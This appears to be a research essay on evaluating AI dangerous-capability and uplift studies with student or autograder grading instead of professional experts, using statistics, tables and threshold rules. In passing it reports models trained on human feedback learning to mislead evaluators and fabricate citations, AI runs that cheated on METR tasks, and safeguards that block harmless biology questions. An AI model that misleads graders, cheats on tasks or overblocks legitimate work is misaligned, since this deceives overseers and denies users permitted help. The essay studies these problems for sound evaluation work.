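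The 40 answers have to be a random sample. The gap on answers sent to professionals because students disagreed may be much larger or smaller than the average gap. An evaluator can deliberately include such answers, but must record how likely each answer was to be chosen and weight it accordingly.

Dorm and Vesterbacka (2026), in *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science*, combined an autograder with expert labels to test their own company's search tool. The autograder checked how many of the required facts a model's answers contained on 179 biomedical questions, with and without the tool. Three experts with PhDs labelled answers to 22 random questions, and each expert labelled answers to six more that covered large and small differences in the autograder's scores. By the autograder's scores, the tool raised the share of required facts by 10.0 percentage points. The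 corrected figure was 15.5 points, with an interval from −1.9 to 33.0.

The autograder agreed with the experts slightly more than they agreed with each other (0.59 against 0.48, adjusted for chance). But the experts labelled too few answers for a precise correction of its errors, so the corrected result doesn't rule out that the tool had no effect. An uplift study would face the same problem. It would need experts to grade separate random samples of the assisted and unassisted plans, because students may misjudge the two groups by different amounts.

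There may also be a limit on how many professional grades the method can save. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that if a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no correction of this kind can reduce the number of reference grades needed by more than half. An evaluation that would otherwise need 80 professional grades would still need at least 40. The proof concerns language models as judges, but students who know less biology than the model they are grading could plausibly face a similar limit. Evaluators usually test the newest and most capable models, so the limit may usually apply.

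Another method estimates how often the cheap grader makes each kind of mistake, then corrects for it. Suppose professionals grade a sample and find that students pass 90% of the plans that would work and 30% of those that wouldn't. If students pass 48% of all the plans, the share that would work is (0.48 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30), or 30%. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses error rates like these to build a statistical test with a controlled rate of false positives. Reusing old rates is risky because a newer model may write more convincing plans that don't work, and students might then pass 40% of them instead of 30%.

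*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) compares a corrected autograder with human grading alone. The autograder's advantage in precision is greatest when about half the answers should pass, and a more accurate autograder has this advantage in more situations. In dangerous-capability evaluations, the share that should pass can be far from half, as in Reflection's uplift trial, where most plans scored zero.

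Correcting the average does not identify which individual grades are wrong. If one plan out of 400 would be enough to cause concern, the evaluator still has to find it.

### The case for an autograder instead of students

Everything so far applies to language models as well as students, and language models are far cheaper. In RAND's 2026 pilot, Dev and colleagues paid research assistants $60 an hour, so one assistant's grades for 48 biology answers took four hours and cost $240. GPT-4.1 graded the same answers in 16 seconds for about $0.16. A crowd worker paid at Prolific's rates would have cost about $64.

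These figures leave out the cost of the reference grades. If three professionals at $150 an hour each spend four hours grading the 48 answers, the reference grades cost $1,800. Adding one assistant brings the total to $2,040, and using GPT-4.1 instead saves only 12%. If the evaluator can reuse the same reference grades for 4,800 answers, the totals are $25,800 with an assistant and $1,816 with GPT-4.1. The autograder's cost advantage therefore depends on how many answers the evaluator can grade before buying new professional grades.

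RAND's accuracy results support using some autograders but not others. In 2025, Persaud and colleagues reported preliminary signs that their autograder matched human experts on laboratory protocols, and called for a more rigorous study. In the 2026 pilot, GPT-4.1's error was lower than the assistants', but Claude 3.5 Haiku's was higher (0.263) with the same rubric. Asking Claude 3.5 Haiku about one rubric item at a time reduced its error to 0.155. The same change seemed to make GPT-4.1 slightly worse, although that difference could be due to chance. These are old models, and current ones are probably better graders.

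For the AI Security Institute's long-form tasks, an autograder graded each plan ten times, and Pencharz and colleagues reported the median. Using the median removes occasional odd grades, but ten runs of the same model are likely to be lenient about the same things, such as a plan that doesn't name its vector. The autograder also sometimes credited a plan with information that wasn't in it, and it couldn't check facts. Pencharz and colleagues published this before February 2025, so current autograders may make such mistakes less often.

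OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss (2025) describes an autograder that used o1-preview to grade long written answers about biological threats. OpenAI checked the autograder's agreement with one trusted biosecurity expert, then adjusted the rubric and the autograder based on the expert's feedback. OpenAI gives no agreement statistic in its description of the check. With only one expert, we can't tell whether the changes made the autograder more accurate or just more like that expert. Having a second expert grade fresh answers would have helped to distinguish the two.

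The best recent result for autograders comes from *InsightPro* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), in which three experts scored 72 AI-written ideas for AI research on six criteria. The experts' scores had an average correlation of 0.57 with each other and 0.59 with GPT-6 Astra's. Liu and colleagues conclude that Astra's scores are roughly as close to an expert's as a second expert's would be. A much weaker model, Qwen3.8-27B, had a correlation of 0.43 with the experts.

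There are several reasons not to apply this directly to biology or chemistry. If the 0.59 is a correlation with the three experts' average, an equally good fourth expert should have reached about 0.67, because averaging reduces the noise in the experts' scores. Correlation also doesn't measure leniency. Astra wrote all 72 ideas, and scoring every one a point too high would not have changed the correlation.

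The exception was soundness, on which Astra did not match the experts' agreement with each other. Soundness is also the criterion closest to whether a laboratory plan would work. In a separate comparison, Liu and colleagues had short ideas expanded into detailed proposals without changing the core idea. For one of their two systems, the average soundness score from Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 rose from 3.79 to 4.08 out of 5. Some of that increase may be fair, since a fuller argument has fewer gaps. But if the assisted plans in an uplift study are more detailed, an autograder, like a student, could give them higher scores for detail rather than quality.

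### Why an autograder still needs professionals

Changing the autograder can change the reported result even when the answers stay the same. In *EJAI* (2026), GPT-4o flagged 7 of 185 claims by AI systems as unsupported (4%), while GPT-6 Astra flagged 25 (14%). Two people rated each claim, and 35 of their 370 labels were "unsupported" (9%). Without the human labels, an evaluator could not have told which autograder was too lenient or too strict.

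The human labels also helped to explain the difference. Both raters had accepted 15 of the 18 claims that only Astra flagged, and 11 of those 15 involved the same issue of scope, repeated across versions of the test. The 11 apparent errors therefore came from one disagreement about how to apply the rule. A professional could settle it once, and the evaluator could then rewrite the rubric.

Autograders need to be checked against experts even when their grades are consistent. *Into the Unknown* (2026) had models grade each submission on open research problems four times. GPT-6 Astra gave the same overall grade every time to 86.5% of submissions, compared with 57.7% for Claude Opus 5.5. But Astra was consistent on some later decisions partly because it judged that no submission met the earlier conditions. A grader that failed everything would be perfectly consistent, so the researchers also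 compared Astra's judgements with experts' criticisms.

Comparing several autograders with each other has the same weakness. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), on an AI coach for dental hygiene, describes how to narrow down the candidate autograders before involving experts, which saves them time. As the paper acknowledges, the screening cannot show whether any remaining autograder is correct.

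### Whether a student with a model counts as a second opinion

A student who asks a language model for help may well grade more accurately than one working alone, but the student's grade may still be a poor check on an autograder, because both grades may depend on the same model.

Suppose a student and an autograder each make errors with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the student works alone and the correlation between their errors is 0.1, averaging the two grades reduces the standard deviation of the error to 1.48. If the student relies on a model similar to the autograder and the correlation is 0.8, averaging reduces it only to 1.90. The evaluator would then have paid for a person and gained almost no accuracy, while the close agreement between the grades would make them look more trustworthy. The problem is worse if the model that wrote the plan is from the same family, since it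 may have the same misconception as the model checking it.

RAND's pilot can't be used to tell how much this matters, because Dev and colleagues don't report which of the assistants, if any, used AI tools. An evaluator could find out by having each student grade an answer alone, locking that grade, and then asking for a second grade after showing the student the autograder's grade and reasons. The first grade is a separate opinion. Comparing it with the second would show whether the autograder's help brings students closer to the professionals or only closer to the autograder.

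Students can also check an autograder without grading the whole plan. If an autograder awards three points because a buffer protocol "uses hydrochloric acid at the temperature of use", a student can look for the acid and the temperature in the text. This would catch invented details like those in the AI Security Institute's tests, and it requires careful reading more than knowledge of chemistry. The student could also check the mass of Tris against a supplier's catalogue for evidence from outside the model. Neither check would show whether an unusual procedure works, so a professional would still have to judge that.

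## How grading errors change a safety decision

A grading error changes a safety decision only if it moves a result across a threshold that triggers action. The same error can therefore change the decision under one rule but not under another.

### What cancels and what doesn't

Suppose professionals give an average of 4.0 out of 10 to plans written without a model and 4.6 to plans written with one. The evaluator would act if the uplift were at least 1 point, or if the assisted plans averaged at least 5.

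| Graders | Unassisted | Assisted | Uplift | Uplift of 1 or more? | Assisted average of 5 or more? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 4.0 | 4.6 | 0.6 | No | No |
| Students who add 1.5 points to every plan | 5.5 | 6.1 | 0.6 | No | Yes |
| Students who add 0.5 points to assisted plans for their polish | 4.0 | 5.1 | 1.1 | Yes | Yes |

The generous students get the fixed score wrong but the uplift right, while the students who reward polish get both wrong, even though their error is only a third as large.

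Leniency cancels out only if each grader scores similar shares of the assisted and unassisted plans. If a student who adds 2 points grades 70% of the assisted plans and 30% of the unassisted ones, and an accurate student grades the rest, the measured uplift is 0.8 points too high (2 × 0.7 − 2 × 0.3).

Adding the same amount to every score also distorts the comparison between groups when the evaluator counts how many answers reach a threshold. In its 2024 study, OpenAI treated an accuracy score of 8 out of 10 as a reason for concern and compared how many participants reached it with and without GPT-4. Suppose scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, and average 5 without GPT-4 and 6 with it. About 7% of the unassisted answers and 16% of the assisted ones then reach 8. If a student grader adds 1.5 points to every score, the shares rise to 23% and 40%, and the difference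 grows from 9 percentage points to 17.

Graders who miss failures can make a model look more capable while understating its improvement over an older one. For its system card on Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), Anthropic had PhD-level biologists write a difficult laboratory protocol, and graders checked it for 18 possible critical failures. Anthropic would have considered the result notable if the group with the model averaged fewer than 1.8 failures. The group averaged 4.3, compared with 6.6 for a group using the older Claude Opus 4.6. Graders who overlooked 60% of the failures would have reported 1.7 and 2.6. The new model's result would then have counted as notable, but its measured lead over the older model would have fallen from 2.3 failures to 0.9.

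### Blinding does not hide polish

Blinded graders can still see which plans are longer and better written. OpenAI found that GPT-4 raised completeness scores by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students, and suggested that the increase might reflect how much people wrote down rather than how much they had found out. A 10% margin on OpenAI's 1-to-10 scale would be 0.9 points, just above the experts' accuracy gain of 0.88, so even a very slight preference among graders for assisted answers could have pushed the gain past the margin.

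Two papers give direct evidence that people mistake polish for accuracy. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that, on programming tasks, training models on human feedback raised people's approval of their answers by 14.3 percentage points but hardly made the answers more correct. The evaluators' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. In *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing* (2025), people who preferred an AI-written text praised its concrete evidence and its citations, which the AI had made up.

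A good reference answer may prevent much of this. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had language models grade answers to 24 open-ended exam questions and found no sign that they preferred longer answers. The official answer accounted for nearly all of the rubric's benefit, since removing the rest made no measurable difference. However, the graders were models rather than students, and when several plans could work, there is no single official answer to compare them with.

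### Amazon's two rules, and what noise does to them

In the Amazon study, Gupta and colleagues set thresholds for both an effect and a level. To count as material uplift, the model had to improve at least one metric by a statistically significant amount and by at least 10% of the metric's range, which is 1 point on their 11-point scales. The improvement had to appear both when people wrote plans with the model from the start and when they used it to revise existing plans. A separate rule was met if experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level for at least 10% of the model-assisted plans. That rule involves no comparison with unassisted plans, so any leniency in the panel's ratings directly affects the result.

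Random noise in grades makes material uplift harder to detect. In biology, Gupta and colleagues compared 49 plans written with the model from the start with 90 written without it. The table shows the approximate chance of detecting a true uplift of 1.5 points with groups of these sizes. These estimates assume a standard deviation of 1.5 points in the plans' true quality and a correction for 20 comparisons, which sets a stricter significance threshold for each.

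| Standard deviation of the noise in a plan's final grade | Chance of detecting the uplift |
|---|---|
| 0 | 97% |
| 1 | 94% |
| 2 | 64% |
| 3 | 31% |

Requiring the uplift to appear in both comparisons lowers the chance further. If each comparison independently had a 64% chance of showing material uplift, both would show it only 41% of the time. Under this rule, noisy graders therefore make a dangerous model more likely to look safe, even if they are fair on average.

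Under the expert-level rule, noise can have the opposite effect. Suppose 5% of plans deserve the expert-level rating, and graders misjudge one in ten of the plans that deserve it and one in ten of those that don't. They would give the rating to 14% of the plans, which is over the limit, because far more plans can be overrated than underrated.

### Chemistry at 69%, biology at 19%

All four domains in the Amazon study passed the 10% limit for expert-level instruction, but only the radiological plans showed material uplift.

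| Domain | Model-assisted plans | Rated expert-level | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 90 | 69% | No |
| Radiological | 78 | 68% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 91 | 26% | No |
| Biology | 94 | 19% | No |

Twelve chemists rated one set of plans and twelve biologists rated the other. The biologists may have had a higher standard for "expert-level", so the ratings don't establish that the model teaches chemistry much better than biology.

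To explain the whole difference, the biologists' standard would have to be much higher. If the instruction was equally good in both fields and its quality followed a bell curve, the two panels' cut-offs would have to be about 1.4 standard deviations apart. The biologists' standard would have given chemistry 50% instead of 69% if the gap were half a standard deviation, and 31% if the gap were one standard deviation.

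Differences of about this size do occur between trained panels. Yeates, Maluf and colleagues (2023), in *Using video-based examiner score comparison and adjustment (VESCA)*, compared eight groups of examiners in a medical school's clinical examination. The most lenient group would have scored the same student 1.85 points higher, out of 27, than the strictest group. The students' average scores had a standard deviation of 1.6 points, so the gap was about 1.2 standard deviations. This comparison somewhat favors the explanation that the panels differed, because it uses the two most extreme of eight groups and because averages over 16 exercises vary less than scores on single performances.

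In the Amazon data, the operational experts, who worked across domains, put the average chance of mass casualties at 19% for the chemical plans and 19.6% for the biological ones. The technical experts, who were different people in each field, put it at 11% for the chemical plans and 2.6% for the biological ones. Either the two technical panels had different standards, or the operational experts missed flaws in the biology.

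However, largely the same technical experts graded the radiological and nuclear plans, and the expert-level shares were 68% and 26%, so a 42-point gap can appear without much change in graders. The scenarios and participants also differed between domains, so some of the gap between chemistry and biology is probably real, though it isn't possible to tell how much from the published figures.

The panels matter less for whether each domain exceeded the 10% limit. A stricter panel would have had to downgrade 54 of the roughly 62 chemistry plans rated expert-level, and 9 of the roughly 18 in biology, to bring each domain's share below that limit.

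The verdict on another of Amazon's limits did depend on the choice of panel. The limit for biology was a 4% average chance of mass casualties, a figure based on past plots. The technical experts' average was below 4% and the operational experts' was far above it, so biology stayed under the limit only because the rule used the lower average. For chemistry, both panels' averages were above the 3% limit.

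### How to separate the panel from the plans

Each group of examiners in the medical examination had seen different students, so the groups' raw averages couldn't show which group was strict. Yeates and colleagues therefore filmed some students and asked all the examiners to score the same videos. The raw averages of the eight groups were at most 1.16 points apart, but the video scores indicated a difference in strictness of 1.85 points. Strict examiners can give good students average scores, so similar scores in two domains wouldn't prove that the panels had similar standards.

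Chemists and biologists can't just swap plans, because each group would be grading outside its field. Both could grade the same harmless protocols from the area where their fields overlap, such as the Tris buffer. An evaluator could also hide reference material among the plans, such as instructions written by people who teach the subject at PhD level. If the biologists rated only half of those instructions as expert-level and the chemists rated nearly all of them that way, much of the gap would come from the panels. A few graders trained in both fields could also link the panels. The shared material should be as similar to the real plans as security allows.

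Evaluators shouldn't automatically adjust the scores for differences in graders' strictness. *Investigating the accuracy of adjusting for examiner differences* (Yeates and McCray, 2024) found in simulations that adjustment removed up to 71% of the error when examiners at two schools differed greatly in strictness. When they didn't differ, adjustment barely helped and sometimes made the scores less accurate.

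### The costs of the two mistakes

Calling a dangerous model safe could contribute to mass casualties, whereas the opposite error delays or restricts a useful product. OpenAI noted in 2024 that most statistical methods guard against false positives, although a false negative could be much more harmful in these evaluations. In its own results, for example, none of the differences was significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if OpenAI had tested nothing else.

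If releasing a dangerous model is R times as bad as holding back a safe one, releasing a model is the better choice only when its chance of being dangerous is below 1 / (1 + R), or about 1% when R is 100.

Suppose the evaluator starts with a 10% chance that a model is dangerous and, with R at 100, will release it only if that chance falls below about 1%. If professional graders who clear 90% of safe models and 5% of dangerous ones clear this model, the chance falls to 0.6%, and the evaluator can release it. If the graders are students who clear 90% of safe models but 20% of dangerous ones, the chance falls only to 2.4%, which is too high. To meet the 1% limit, the students could clear at most 8% of dangerous models. With R at 10, the limit would be about 9%, and the students would be good enough.

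Nobody knows R very precisely. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues that limits for misuse should rest on expected harm, but acknowledges that data on biological risk are scarce and that experts' estimates of the uplift at each stage are still missing. How R should affect the decision is clearer. *Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples* (2026), on approving manufacturing processes, shows that as wrongful approval becomes worse relative to wrongful rejection, the best rule approves fewer processes and rejects more good ones.

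Amazon's rule for material uplift requires evidence that a model is dangerous. An evaluator could reverse this burden of proof and require evidence that the uplift is below 1 point. Suppose the measured uplift is 0.5 points. With noise of 2 points, as in the earlier example, the result is not significant, but the upper limit of a 90% confidence interval is 1.2, so the evaluator can't rule out material uplift. Without noise, the upper limit is 0.9 and the model passes. Reversing the burden would also improve the incentives. Worse graders make a finding of uplift less likely under Amazon's rule, but under the reversed rule a developer who wanted to release a model would gain from hiring better graders.

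Overestimating a model's danger also does harm. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in 2026, it admitted that its safeguards were stricter than ideal and sometimes blocked harmless requests. Zvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, complained that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions would send users to an older model. These restrictions fall partly on biologists doing legitimate work, and a student panel that overrated every model would extend them to models that don't need them.

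### Lenient students as a first screen

Because missing a workable plan is worse than raising a false alarm, students who grade too generously could still be useful. They could grade every plan and send any that look even slightly workable to professionals. The professionals would spend some time on false alarms, but they would correct them before anyone made a decision.

Suppose 20 of 400 plans would work. Students flag 19 of those and 30% of the other 380, so professionals grade 133 plans instead of 400. Of the 267 plans the students reject, one would work, or about 0.4%. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) calls this share the false omission rate.

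A low false omission rate can be misleading when few plans are workable. If the students missed 6 of the 20 workable plans, the rate would be only 2.2%, and even a screen that flagged nothing would have a rate of only 5%. The evaluator should also report the share of workable plans that the screen misses, which is 30% in the first case and 100% in the second.

The main objection to this approach is that lay graders may not be reliably lenient, although there is good reason to expect them to overrate many plans. In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could not replace scarce experts in developing novel weapons, partly because the model tends to make mistakes that "require significant expertise to catch". Students would probably miss those mistakes and think the model more dangerous than it is. Similarly, an expert who tested Mythos Preview warned that the model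 may seem most helpful to people working outside their own field, because they can't recognise its errors.

But students may also underrate a plan that is terse or takes an unfamiliar route, as the translation crowd did with the heavily reworded human translation. Suppose students grade a point too high on average, with noise of 2 points, and reject plans they grade below 4. They would reject a plan that deserves a 7 only 2% of the time. If one workable plan in ten takes an unfamiliar route that lowers the students' grade by 5 points, they would reject those plans 69% of the time. Overall, they would miss 9% of the workable plans, and about three-quarters of those would be unfamiliar ones. Lowering the cutoff further would catch some of them but would also send professionals many more hopeless plans.

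Professionals can check the screen by regrading a random sample of the rejected plans, but this adds back much of the work the screen saves. To be 95% confident that fewer than 3 of the 267 rejected plans would work, they would have to regrade 169 and find none that would. Adding the 133 flagged plans brings their total to 302 of the original 400. The screen saves much more work if the evaluator can reuse it on similar plans without repeating the whole check.

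The same arithmetic applies when an evaluator searches a model's answers for rare harmful ones. If 1% of answers are harmful, a test needs 299 prompts to have a 95% chance of catching at least one, according to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026). This figure assumes that the grader recognises every harmful answer. If students overlook 40% of them, the evaluator needs 498 prompts for the same chance. More prompts would not help with a kind of harm that the students never recognise.

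### How much error each use can tolerate

A large grading error doesn't change how models rank if it is the same for every model, but it can if it differs between models by more than their scores do. *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (2026) compared rubric scores for models' work with program-checked results. After adjusting for the task and the checked result, one model's rubric scores were still 26.8 percentage points lower than expected, and another's were 11.6 points higher. Some of this difference may be fair credit for good work that the automatic check missed, and the paper calls for experts to examine that possibility. If most of the difference is bias, it could easily reverse the ranking of two similar models.

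Evaluators can also tolerate a constant offset when they track progress, provided the graders and the rules stay the same. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, Gemini 3.8 Flash marked student projects 10 points lower than teaching assistants did, and GPT-6 Sol marked them 48 points lower. An evaluator who switched from Gemini 3.8 Flash to GPT-6 Sol between releases would see scores drop by 38 points even if the work had not changed. A change in the rules can matter even more. *Five Things* (2026) reports estimates by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, of the length of task that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete with a 50% success rate. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR excluded the affected runs, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success.

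Grading errors don't change a decision to clear a model for release if they are smaller than the distance between the model's result and the limit. In the medical examination, adjusting for strictness moved 26.9% of students by at least a tenth of the class ranking but changed only one pass-or-fail result. In another of the group's studies, with a different cut-off, up to 16% of results could have changed. Student graders might therefore be adequate for clearing a weak model that is far from the limit, even if they couldn't rank it accurately against similar models.

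Frontier models are now much closer to capability thresholds. In its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not reach its threshold for novel weapons, but called this judgement "much less clear" than for earlier models. Such decisions can also rest on little evidence from professionals. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination* agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about Mythos 5.1 but noted that the human evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts, only three of them for chemistry. Those three rated the model's help 3, 3 and 0. The median is 3, but it would have been 1 if one of the experts who gave a 3 had given a 1.
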